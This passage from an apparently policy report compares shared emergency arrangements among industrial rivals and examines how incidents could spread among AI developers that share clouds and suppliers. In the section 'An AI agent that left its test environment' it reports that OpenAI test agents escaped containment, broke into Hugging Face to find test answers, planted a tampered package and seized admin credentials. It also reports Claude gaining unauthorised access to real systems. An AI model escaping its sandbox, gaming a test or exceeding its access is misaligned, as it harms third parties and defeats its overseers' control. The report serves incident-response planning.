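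Responsibility at the national level was harder to settle. When a parliamentary committee asked who was in charge of biosecurity across the country, Lord Rooker, a Defra minister, replied, "Frankly, you cannot get an answer to that." The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* recommended that one minister coordinate biosecurity.

### Would a joint emergency plan have helped?

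An emergency response plan would probably have started too late. The virus seems to have left the site between 20 and 25 July, and nobody there knew about it until August. Such a plan starts only when someone notices a problem, and the first visible sign was a sick cow on someone else's land. The theft of model weights could be just as hard to notice while it is happening.

People noticed the flood, and the two organisations worked together on it to some extent. The institute told Merial to stop discharging, and its safety officer inspected the manholes, which were full but not overflowing. If he had known that the water probably contained live virus, he might also have thought to keep lorries off the ground above the pipes.

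The better argument for a joint plan is that writing one would have required the neighbours to tell each other what was in their waste. This might have brought the facts about the virus and the pipes together years earlier. But Defra's inspector had already brought the two organisations together without solving the problem, and they failed to agree a protocol even after an outbreak and with a licence condition requiring one. Even with better information, someone would still have needed the authority to decide who would pay for new pipes, or to stop the work until somebody did.

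During the outbreak, the institute's scientists were diagnosing the disease and tracing its spread while investigators examined the institute's own laboratory as a possible source. The institute told Anderson that being under investigation had affected the sharing of information with Defra and reduced its role in decisions, especially early on. A joint plan could settle in advance how an organisation under suspicion should keep helping and who should check its work, as a Danish laboratory did in this outbreak by repeating the institute's genetic tests.

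Pirbright is weaker evidence about how rivals would behave on a shared site, because the institute and Merial did not compete. The institute did research and diagnosis, while Merial sold vaccines, rented its premises from the institute, and paid it to treat waste and provide animal facilities. They still failed to share important information, so neighbours can communicate poorly even when they are not rivals. Competition might well have made this worse, because Merial kept secret from its competitors which strain it was producing at any time, and a neighbour worried about the drains would have needed to know that.

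## Have commercial rivals kept shared emergency arrangements in other industries?

Commercial rivals have kept shared emergency arrangements in several industries, in one case since 1955. Most of these arrangements are looser than a joint emergency plan, because each company keeps its own plan and can decline to help the others. There is decent evidence that they work for fires and storms, but very little that they work for cyberattacks, where companies have more secrets to protect and may all be in danger at once.

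### Fire crews on the Houston Ship Channel

In April 1947 the ship Grandcamp exploded at the docks in Texas City. According to Defense Daily, the devastation convinced plant managers on the Houston Ship Channel that they needed a way to help each other, and in 1955 they formed what is now Channel Industries Mutual Aid (CIMA). BIC Magazine's *CIMA aids in Houston Ship Channel incident response* puts CIMA's membership at over 100 companies and public bodies. The members run it themselves. In 1999 the chairman worked for Occidental Chemical and the two vice chairmen for Lubrizol and Lyondell-Citgo Refining.

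The City of La Porte's *Ordinance No. 99-2308* (1999) contains CIMA's 1997 membership agreement and bylaws. A company that wants to join must already be able to handle ordinary emergencies alone. If it stores flammable liquids, for example, it must be able to supply a quarter of the resources for putting out a fire in its largest tank. It must also normally have a crew of at least four on call day and night. A CIMA committee inspects the site before the members vote on the application. These conditions make it hard for a company to save money by relying on its competitors' fire engines.

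A member that wants help calls CIMA and describes the location, type and size of the emergency. CIMA alerts other members from a list agreed in advance. Those members don't have to respond, and they aren't liable if they don't. Crews that come wait at the gate until the host tells them to enter, then work under the host's officials. The host can therefore control what a competitor's staff see, which may be why the agreement has no confidentiality clause.

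The host also pays to replace the materials that the other companies used and to repair or replace their damaged equipment, even if the lender was careless, though not if the lender was grossly negligent. It takes on most legal claims arising from the response on its property. To show that they could afford this, companies need either $10 million of liability insurance per occurrence or a net worth of $20 million. A manager deciding whether to send a fire engine to a competitor's plant therefore has little to lose financially.

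Every member must send at least one person to the annual general drill or training session, and to a drill for its own part of the channel. General meetings take place every two months. A member that misses three in a row may go on probation and lose its vote, and it can be expelled after more than a year on probation.

The scheme has dealt with real disasters. On 23 October 1989 the Phillips Petroleum plant near Pasadena, Texas, exploded. The chief of Pasadena's fire department was about a mile away, at his day job with another company, and both his department and his employer belonged to CIMA. According to Channel Industries Mutual Aid's *CIMA History*, the Texas House of Representatives commended CIMA that December for helping a member after a "tragic accident", presumably this one. The commendation shows that help came and that people valued it, but not how much difference it made. CIMA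 says it formally reviews its performance after each incident, and those reviews would be better evidence.

### One site company for more than sixty others

German chemical parks often have a separate company run shared services, so rivals don't need to agree among themselves. Currenta runs Chempark, at former Bayer group sites in Leverkusen, Dormagen and Krefeld-Uerdingen. Currenta has about 3,400 employees and serves more than 60 companies. A works fire brigade responds to emergencies, and tenants presumably pay for it through their service contracts. Tenants can also tell the site company what chemicals they keep without telling a competitor next door. European rules on neighbouring chemical plants may still require some tenants to exchange information directly.

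This arrangement faced an unusually hard test on 27 July 2021, when a tank exploded at a waste centre in Leverkusen run by Currenta, the company that tenants relied on in emergencies. Euronews (2021) reported that the explosion killed seven people and injured 31, all of whom worked at the site.

The immediate response was fast. Dräger (2021), in *Currenta Incident in Leverkusen-Bürrig, Germany*, a presentation by an official from the regional authority in Darmstadt, gives the times:

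| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:37 | Emergency call to the works fire brigade |
| 9:46 | Fire brigade arrives |
| 9:49 | Sirens sound in Leverkusen |
| 9:51 | Warning goes out by app |
| 10:00 | Police close the motorways |
| 11:02 | Public information line opens |
| 12:15 | Fire brigade reports the fire out |

*Explosion hits Leverkusen chemicals park* (Brown, 2021) reports that regional emergency services and teams from Cologne joined the site's own crews. Some 300 firefighters kept the fire from reaching another tank of toxic waste, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *Two dead, many injured in Chempark explosion*.

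Communication after the emergency went much worse. CHEManager's *Currenta Criticized over Accident Communication* (2021) reports that it emerged months later that large volumes of firefighting water containing toxic chemicals had gone into the Rhine, and campaign groups accused the company of not being straightforward about it. By then the state's environment ministry had already given the state parliament several written reports on the accident. A shared service that causes harm has a reason to play it down, so neighbours also need information from someone else.

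Investigators took years to identify a probable cause. An interim expert report found that a chemical reaction had raised the pressure faster than the tank's safety devices could release it, according to The Local's *Chemical reaction likely to blame for deadly blast at German plant* (2021). By October 2021 prosecutors were investigating three people for negligence. In July 2026 they dropped the investigation of Currenta's employees, Krieger reports in *Fünf Jahre nach der Explosion*. Prosecutors now think dangerous waste from Denmark probably triggered the explosion, according to RTL's *Explosion in Leverkusen* (2026), and they are still investigating, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Fünf Jahre nach Katastrophe* (2026). If they are right, even a careful site company was exposed to whatever its customers sent it, much as the treatment plant at Pirbright was exposed to Merial's waste.

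Customers also lost the service. The first of the four incinerators took eleven months to restart, according to Krieger's *Chronik der Katastrophe*, and all four now run under stricter rules on what waste they accept. The centre handled hazardous waste from Chempark, so the tenants presumably had to send theirs elsewhere during the shutdown. A team of outside experts reviewed Currenta's safety management while the plant restarted in stages. It also set up a group of interested neighbours to discuss progress, according to Oeko-Institut's *Review of the Currenta GmbH & Co. OHG safety management system*.

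Jasi notes in *At least two killed in explosion at German chemical disposal site* that the Leverkusen waste centre served the chemical park but stood outside its premises. The accident therefore does not show how the park's tenants would have coped if the explosion had destroyed the fire station or spread to their own plants.

### Power companies after storms and cyberattacks

American electricity companies have lent each other repair crews for decades. Their biggest test came in October 2012, when Superstorm Sandy and its aftermath cut off more than 8.5 million customers. Stockton (2016), in *Superstorm Sandy*, a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that 80 companies sent tens of thousands of people, some from the West Coast. Within two weeks, 99% of the customers who could receive power had it back. Some of the companies hit had prepared badly, and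 nobody can know how long repairs would have taken without help, but no single company had enough crews for damage on that scale.

Stockton explains why the system makes economic sense. Keeping enough staff for a very rare storm would be extremely expensive, and a company would struggle to justify the cost to its shareholders or to the state commissions that regulate it. Lending crews lets everyone draw on a much larger workforce. It also reveals very little, because repairing a power line is much the same job everywhere. (Many of these companies have local monopolies, so they are weaker rivals than oil refiners.)

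In 2016 the industry extended the idea to cyberattacks. The Cyber Mutual Assistance programme is open to any organisation that supplies electricity or materially supports its supply, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, in *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*. The council consists of company chief executives and trade association leaders who deal with the federal government. Each participant names a senior employee with technical expertise as its coordinator, who can ask one or all of the other coordinators for help in an emergency. Help is voluntary, short-term and advisory, so the company under attack stays in charge, and it pays the helpers' expenses.

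Borrowed computer experts may see far more than borrowed linemen, so the rules here cover confidentiality at much greater length than those in Houston. Participants sign the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016). It covers everything they tell each other in the programme and everything they observe, including what is on a computer screen. They may use the information only for the programme, except that a company may also use it and share it internally to deal with an actual or threatened cyber emergency of its own. Companies can therefore use what they learn from one participant's emergency to protect themselves, but they may not use its secrets commercially.

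The agreement also deals with some awkward details:

- If a court or authority demands another company's information, the recipient must notify the other participants within five business days. It may comply seven business days after notifying them.
- Nobody guarantees that the information is accurate, which probably makes it easier to send a warning before all the facts are clear.
- A company can leave with ten days' notice, but its main confidentiality duties last another ten years.

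The American Public Power Association says participants can train and exercise together at two in-person meetings a year. The industry also holds larger exercises, such as GridEx III in November 2015, which involved more than 360 organisations and 4,400 people. In a separate session, 32 electricity executives and senior officials worked through a scenario of widespread power cuts.

The council counts more than 190 members in the programme, serving over 85% of American electricity and gas customers. The programme's record in real attacks is much harder to judge. The American Public Power Association's summary of its first ten years describes the help on offer but not how often anyone has sent it. Members also receive alerts and briefings, so the programme may well be useful even if they rarely send help, but nothing in its record compares with the response to Sandy.

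Stockton saw two reasons cyber assistance would be harder. During Sandy, the companies sending crews knew the storm would not reach them. In a cyberattack, any of them might be next, and an attacker might return to hit the same company again, so executives would have good reason to keep their experts at home. Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities*, an opinion piece, argues more strongly that if a second company were attacked the next day, every other company would be busy protecting itself.

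The other difficulty is that each company has its own control systems, often old and unusual, and an outsider who tries to reconfigure them could disable them. Stockton suggested finding simpler jobs for outside helpers so that the company's own specialists could concentrate on the control systems. He also wanted exercises in which executives would have to decide whether to lend scarce staff while their own companies were in danger. Such exercises test willingness to cooperate better than asking executives about it beforehand.

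### Banks that prepare for each other's failure

Banks have a stronger reason than most companies to worry about a competitor's collapse, because customers who cannot reach their money at one bank may start to doubt the others. In 2015 the US Treasury and the financial industry rehearsed an attack like the one on Sony Pictures the year before, in which all critical systems failed, including backups. Sony had needed 27 days to restore basic operations. According to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), the exercises led financial companies and their trade associations to create Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit that sets standards for protecting customers' account data.

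Sheltered Harbor is now a subsidiary of FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps financial companies exchange warnings about threats. FS-ISAC's *The Best Defense Is Plan C* identifies two services that nearly every institution must restore to maintain public confidence: letting customers see their balances and withdraw at least some of their money. Restoring these two services is a much smaller task than rebuilding all of a bank's systems.

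Each night, a Sheltered Harbor member copies its account data in a standard format, encrypts it and puts it in a vault isolated from its other systems. It also chooses a platform that could restore the data. If its ordinary recovery plans are failing, it issues a warning and prepares to activate the Sheltered Harbor plan. Once authorised, it gives customers basic access while repairs continue. Independent auditors check members that want certification.

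Sheltered Harbor's founders first imagined one secure bunker for everybody's data, but realised that it would be a single point of failure. According to American Banker's *Banks' underground data vault is evolving*, they switched to a system in which banks could store each other's encrypted data. One outside expert expected banks to worry that a competitor might read it. Sheltered Harbor's chief executive, Trey Maust, replied that small banks were fairly collegial, though he accepted that this might fade as banks grew. Where competition was a problem, banks could instead use the companies that already processed their accounts.

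The current standard requires each institution to control its own vault. Since 2024, Sheltered Harbor has also had an approved design for vaults on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *AWS and Sheltered Harbor partner to help financial firms protect against ransomware* (2024). Neither approach requires a bank to trust a competitor with its data. However, if most banks chose the same cloud, they would partly recreate the single bunker.

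Sheltered Harbor's membership grew quickly at first. Meinert (2016) reported at the launch that participants held almost 60% of American retail banking and brokerage accounts. A year later, *Wall Street Teams Up to Help Save Client Data in Cyber Attack* (Surane, 2017) reported that they held 70% of retail accounts. Sheltered Harbor's 2025 figure is about 72% of deposit accounts, so coverage seems to have changed little in eight years, although the measures may differ slightly. Fees were modest in the early years, from $250 for the smallest firms to $50,000 for large banks.

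The 2025 overview reports no use of the vault in a real emergency. An emergency vault might be worth having even if it goes unused for decades, but the only evidence that this one would work comes from certificates and rehearsals.

### What made cooperation last?

| Arrangement | Who directs the response | Who pays | Evidence from real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston mutual aid | The plant that asked for help | The plant that asked for help | Help in real disasters, but no measured effect |
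| Chempark | The site company's fire brigade, with public crews | Probably the tenants, through service contracts | A fast response in 2021, then poor communication |
| Electricity storm aid | The company with the damage | The company with the damage | Power back for 99% of customers in two weeks after Sandy |
| Electricity cyber aid | The company under attack | The company under attack | No count of deployments in the ten-year summary |
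| Sheltered Harbor | The failing institution | Each member, for its own vault and fees | No reported activation |

Rivals have an obvious reason to cooperate when harm can spread from one to another, a danger that plant managers in Houston saw clearly after Texas City. That harm can also be a loss of public confidence, which is what worried the banks. Rivals can also have reason to cooperate when harm won't spread, because they may need help themselves later. A power company in California lost nothing when New Jersey lost power, but it might want the same help after an earthquake.

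Protecting trade secrets seems to matter just as much. Companies lent firefighters and linemen freely because these workers learn little about the business they are helping. Where helpers would see more, rivals put much more effort into limiting what anyone could learn or do with the information. Electricity companies used a detailed contract, banks used encryption, and Chempark's tenants deal with a site company that is not their competitor.

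All the arrangements also have some outside support, though the companies are often not ordered to cooperate. Ball (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that mandatory security standards in electricity cover incident response and complement the industry's voluntary sharing. The Treasury runs the exercises that produced Sheltered Harbor, which bank regulators refer to in their guidance. Houston's scheme relies least on the authorities, but its members' emergency plans must meet federal workplace safety rules, and the insurance requirement gives some assurance that a company can pay for the help it receives. In these cases government sets a minimum standard for each company and leaves much of the cooperation to the industry.

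Long acquaintance probably helps too. Managers who meet every two months know whom to call, and electricity executives had decades of storms to work out how to share out crews. But acquaintance can't be enough by itself, as the long-standing neighbours at Pirbright showed. The Houston companies also have rules about attendance, inspections and drills, with penalties for members that ignore them.

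Shared emergency arrangements require some members to be safe enough to help the others, and this is the condition most likely to fail. A fire or storm usually leaves most members unharmed, but a fault in software they all use might not. Sheltered Harbor addresses this by having each bank prepare its own recovery in advance, so that the bank needs less help from competitors during an emergency.

These cases probably make cooperation look easier than it is, because they are schemes that survived. Rivals who never agreed would not have left bylaws or membership figures to study. Even these schemes require fairly little of their members: common procedures, a minimum level of preparation and a promise to pay for any help received. Neither the Houston agreement nor the electricity programme obliges a company to send its own staff to a competitor during an emergency.

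## What do rival AI developers share, and how can an incident spread through it?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two biggest buyers of rented AI computing, both rent from Microsoft and Amazon. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) ranks Microsoft a distant third among buyers and Meta fourth. Anthropic also rents from Google and SpaceX, which make competing models. An incident could spread between such companies by at least six routes. Harm has already spread by some of these routes, but the companies have disclosed few cases of it spreading from one leading developer to another.

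### Who rents from whom

OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). It has since added smaller suppliers such as TensorWave, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Anthropic listed its main suppliers in May 2026 in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the dates of the earlier deals.

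Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each its supplier, competitor, investor and customer. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of Grok (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026), and now calls its AI business SpaceXAI. Willison (2026) quotes the filing in which SpaceX describes renting computing to Anthropic while training its own model.

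| Developer | Supplier | Date | What they have disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion commitment | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Signed by November 2026 | About $300 billion | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Amazon | February 2026 | Strategic partnership | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | November 2026 | 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years | Dina |
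| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity | AllMind |
| Anthropic | Google, with Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of them by the end of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | Capacity at two data centres, Colossus 1 and 2 | Willison |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its owner | May 2026 | Training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 | Willison |
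| Google | Itself | October 2026 | Needs computing for its own AI as well as for customers such as Anthropic | Forlini |
| Meta | Outside suppliers | November 2026 | $65.2 billion in signed contracts | AIStockWire |

Anthropic also has deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). But at least $389.9 billion of its $475 billion or more in cloud commitments goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) adds that Google's chips and SpaceX account for more of the money than Amazon or Microsoft do.

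Colossus 2 is the closest case to two rivals sharing one industrial site. When Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, Axios reported that xAI would continue at Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing later that month described agreements with Anthropic that cover both sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic and xAI may still use separate halls, power lines and management systems at Colossus 2, as two factories on the same street would.

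### How much do two customers have in common?

Developers that use the same cloud supplier may share very little physical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic could both use Microsoft but run in data centres in different countries, with only the supplier's staff, policies and finances in common.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls a group of data centres in one area a "region". Customers in the same region depend on some of the same software services, even when they use separate buildings. Two customers in one building also depend on the same power, cooling and network connections, and a fire could stop both.

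The management layer, by contrast, can link customers who share neither a building nor a region. If a provider checks everyone's identity through software in Virginia, a fault there can lock out a customer in Europe whose own machines are still working.

Developers can share a chip supplier even if they have no cloud provider in common. OpenAI and Anthropic both use NVIDIA's chips, so a design flaw or a shortage could affect both. A shortage would take weeks or months to cause harm, while a flaw that attackers already knew about could do damage much sooner. Both have some protection, since OpenAI is taking AMD chips from TensorWave and Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and AMD.

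Outsiders can't tell how much the rivals share. Most of the announcements give an amount of money or electricity, but not a region or building. Even the list of suppliers is incomplete. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of companies that supply it, invest in it or host its equipment. It found eighteen relationships, only four of which are named in both the prospectus and the other company's filings. Akamai, for example, reported a deal with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion that the prospectus does not mention.

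A provider knows where it has put each customer, but the customers may well not know who their neighbours are. At Pirbright, by contrast, each organisation knew whose waste was in the other pipe. Anyone planning for emergencies among AI developers would first need the provider to tell them where customers are placed, or to act on that information for them.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Since about the end of September 2026, it has been signing leases for its own data centres, which outside partners will build and manage. This should reduce what it shares with rivals, but if other developers hire the same partners, they could all come to depend on them.

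### When the provider breaks down

The best documented route is a provider outage. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault hit AWS's region in Northern Virginia and took about fourteen and a half hours to clear. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to the software that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of this software fell out of sync. One put an old set of addresses in place, and the other deleted that set as out of date, which left no addresses.

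New connections to the database failed immediately. AWS's engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, because it also relied on the database. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that, so its engineers had to work one out carefully during the outage.

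Machines that customers had already started kept running, so a developer in the middle of training a model might have noticed little. A developer that needed extra machines to serve its users could have had to wait until the early afternoon. Some customers outside the region also could not sign in.

For nearly three hours customers could not open or update support requests either. AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but a related system then returned wrong responses and blocked legitimate users. An emergency plan for tenants therefore needs a way to reach the provider that doesn't run on the provider's own equipment.

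Amazon told everyone at once by posting public updates through the day, and AWS promises to publish a summary after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers. This is reasonable for an outage, where nobody gains much from secrecy. The summary does not name any AI developer among the affected customers, so the case is better evidence of the route an incident can take than of harm to rivals. SpaceXAI's apology to its "compute partners" after the failure in Memphis in September 2026 comes closer to showing such harm.

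### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Common-cause failures matter because they undo the protection that users get from having several suppliers. Suppose two developers are each out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, the share of time for which both are down is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is about 53 minutes a year, so a business that could switch between the two developers' models would almost always have one that worked.

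Now suppose that half of each developer's downtime comes from a provider they share, and that the provider's failures always stop both. They are then down together for that 0.5% of the time. Each is also down for roughly another 0.5% for reasons of its own, and those failures will occasionally coincide:

0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.005025, or about 0.5%

The joint downtime is now about 44 hours a year, fifty times as much, although neither developer has become any less reliable. Smaller amounts of sharing also have a large effect:

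| Share of each developer's downtime that comes from the common provider | Time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |

If only a hundredth of the downtime has a common cause, the rivals are down at the same time for twice as long as they would be if their failures were independent. They may therefore have good reason to worry about a shared provider even if it causes very few of their problems.

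These percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on how easily each developer can move its work. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes work among different providers and chips, which should reduce the share of its downtime that any one provider can cause. The drawback is that Anthropic has more neighbours and probably keeps copies of its model weights in more places. The calculation covers only outages, not theft.

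### An AI agent that left its test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which means they could operate computers by themselves, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that it could measure their full abilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives most of the dates:

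| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a software store in its research network, and tells the store's maker, JFrog, about a flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
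| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face therefore did not learn who was responsible until nine days after the break-in began. By then it had told the local police, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). It had also announced that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, though it did not know which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

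The two companies were in contact on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, but they didn't make the connection until they compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. An agreed routine for comparing evidence might have saved a few days, although it isn't clear how much of this evidence either company had on 17 July.

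A routine between companies would not have helped with the earlier delay, which happened inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of those messages. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. As at Pirbright, people had some of the relevant information well before anyone treated the situation as an emergency.

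The agents took four private Hugging Face code repositories and some internal data, and accessed users' private files. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to controlling machines across several groups of servers, so a response that started with arranging a meeting would probably have come too late.

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI came forward, but it could not switch off the agents, which were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. Only OpenAI could do that, and it didn't yet know that it needed to. This is fairly good evidence for the second premise of the shared-site argument, that neither party can contain the harm alone.

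OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify the owners. It said it had found no broader harm to those services.

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and a rival developer that kept private data there would have been exposed to the same agents. An incident can therefore spread from one developer, through a service that many developers use, to that service's other customers. Hugging Face itself does not compete with OpenAI at training the most capable models, and the two do not share a data centre.

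On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment again in September, after the company had improved its security, and that OpenAI paused training for the second time.

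### Common software

The software store that the agents exploited in July was Artifactory, a JFrog product that keeps approved software packages and supplies them to other programs. OpenAI ran its own copy. The agents found several previously unreported flaws in it, and other companies running the same version presumably had the same flaws.

A flaw like this harms a rival only if someone exploits it in the rival's systems, which could happen the same day or never. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July and later helped it test repairs. Telling the supplier first is normal practice because a public warning would also inform attackers, but it leaves a rival using the product waiting for a repair without knowing that anything is wrong. OpenAI also blocked the first flaw, but the agents got out through a different one within days.

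A break-in at the supplier itself could be much worse, because an intruder who controlled its updates could send the same harmful program to every customer, perhaps within hours. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this happened to JFrog. The agents did plant a tampered package under a trusted name in OpenAI's own copy of the store, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run it.

### Barriers between tenants

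The barriers between tenants matter most for model weights and other secrets. If the barriers failed, one developer (or an intruder who had rented a machine nearby) could read a rival's data and might need only minutes to copy something valuable. Large files such as weights would take longer to copy, so the victim would have some chance of noticing.

The July incident tested one such barrier. The agents took over an application that somebody had left open to the public on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so its other customers were safe from attack through the platform, but the barrier did not protect Hugging Face, which was outside it.

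The barriers between Hugging Face's users did fail. One of the private files the agents downloaded belonged to a user who had done nothing to let them in. Hugging Face rents far less to its users than a cloud provider rents to OpenAI, but the case shows that harm can pass through a shared AI service to a customer who was not the original target.

### Control of the management layer

An intruder in the provider's management layer could bypass those barriers and copy several developers' weights, lock those developers out or shut down their machines. Developers would notice a shutdown at once but might not discover the copying for weeks.

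None of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 described here went that far. On 19 July OpenAI's agents did gain administrator's control over a system that manages its research machines in the cloud, along with credentials for some of its other cloud services. They used this access in a way that may have exposed a small part of its research network to the internet. All of this happened inside OpenAI's own area, and the agents never gained the provider's authority over other tenants. The incident still indicates what control over such a system allows and how hard it can be to remove an intruder who has it, since OpenAI had to rebuild the whole group of machines.

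This route is probably the strongest reason for a joint plan, but it also has the least evidence behind it. If developers wait for a clear example before preparing, that example could be the theft of several companies' models at once.

### Emergency measures that hurt the neighbours

A provider can also harm one tenant while helping another. During the October 2025 outage, AWS limited how fast customers could start new machines so that its own systems could catch up. It also delayed some background work to prioritise requests that needed an immediate answer. These measures had an immediate effect that lasted for hours. AWS rationed by type of work and did not report favouring particular customers, so a developer that needed many new machines would have suffered more than one that didn't.

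Some of AI developers' providers also compete with them, which is a further worry. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". In a shortage, SpaceX might have to choose between Grok and Claude, and Google between its own models and Anthropic's. Neither company is known to have made such a choice in an emergency. Even a fair decision might look suspicious to the company that lost machines, so developers and providers have good reason to agree on the order of priority beforehand.

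If a provider had to disconnect part of a data centre to contain one developer's dangerous agent, other tenants there would also lose service, within minutes and perhaps without an explanation. Developers that moved their work elsewhere might compete for the same spare machines. The more developers plan to move in an emergency, the less likely the spare machines will be enough for everyone.

### Incidents that stay with one company

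Many AI incidents do not pass through shared infrastructure. A criminal who uses one company's model to write fraudulent emails needs only an account with that company, and the effect on its rivals would be the same if every developer had its own data centre. Shared infrastructure also makes no difference when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an employee takes trade secrets to a new job. Rivals may still want to hear about these incidents, because the criminal may try their models next and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes works on another's, but a warning is enough for that. Misuse calls for a joint response only when its target is something the developers share, for example when somebody uses a model to attack the cloud provider that several of them rent from.

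## Who is in charge when the shared site is a cloud?

A cloud provider can do part of a site operator's job, because it runs the equipment its tenants share and can cut off a tenant that endangers the others. But it usually can't see what a developer's models are doing, and it may compete with the developer or have caused the emergency itself. So a shared cloud has no obvious "controlling mind" of the kind Callaghan's team wanted at Pirbright. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union now supervise the largest clouds, but only to protect banks and other financial firms.

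### Where the provider's responsibility stops

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security work between the company and its customers. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets several customers share one physical machine. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers their data, their applications and the permissions that control who can use them.

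How AWS and the developer divide responsibility depends on the service. A developer that rents a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one) must patch the machine's operating system and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. If the developer keeps files in AWS's storage service, AWS runs the operating system, and the developer manages only the data, its encryption and the permissions. A large developer probably uses both kinds of service, so an emergency plan would need to cover each service separately.

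This division covers everyday security but doesn't settle who leads in an emergency that involves both parties' responsibilities. Suppose an intruder steals a password from a developer's employee and then finds a flaw that gives access to AWS's management layer. The developer was responsible for the password and AWS for the flaw. Each would start work on its own part of the breach and would need evidence held by the other.

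### Telling a customer about an incident

The providers' standard contracts settle some of this. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google must notify a customer "promptly and without undue delay" once it learns that a breach of its own security has exposed, altered or destroyed the customer's data. The notice must describe the incident, the customer's affected resources, Google's response and what the customer should do. Google can send what it knows at first and add the rest later. The addendum's definition of customer data includes more than personal data, so the theft of model weights through a breach of Google's security should also require notice.

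AWS's standard customer agreement has no clause on notice of security incidents. Its service terms add a data protection addendum for customers who handle personal data. For its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by staff in the EU, AWS (2025) promises notice "without undue delay", but only when a breach of its security affects personal data. AWS's general privacy page also uses "customer data" to mean personal data, which suggests that its other promises may be just as narrow. Model weights are not obviously personal data, so a developer relying on a promise limited to personal data might have no right to be told that someone had stolen its weights.

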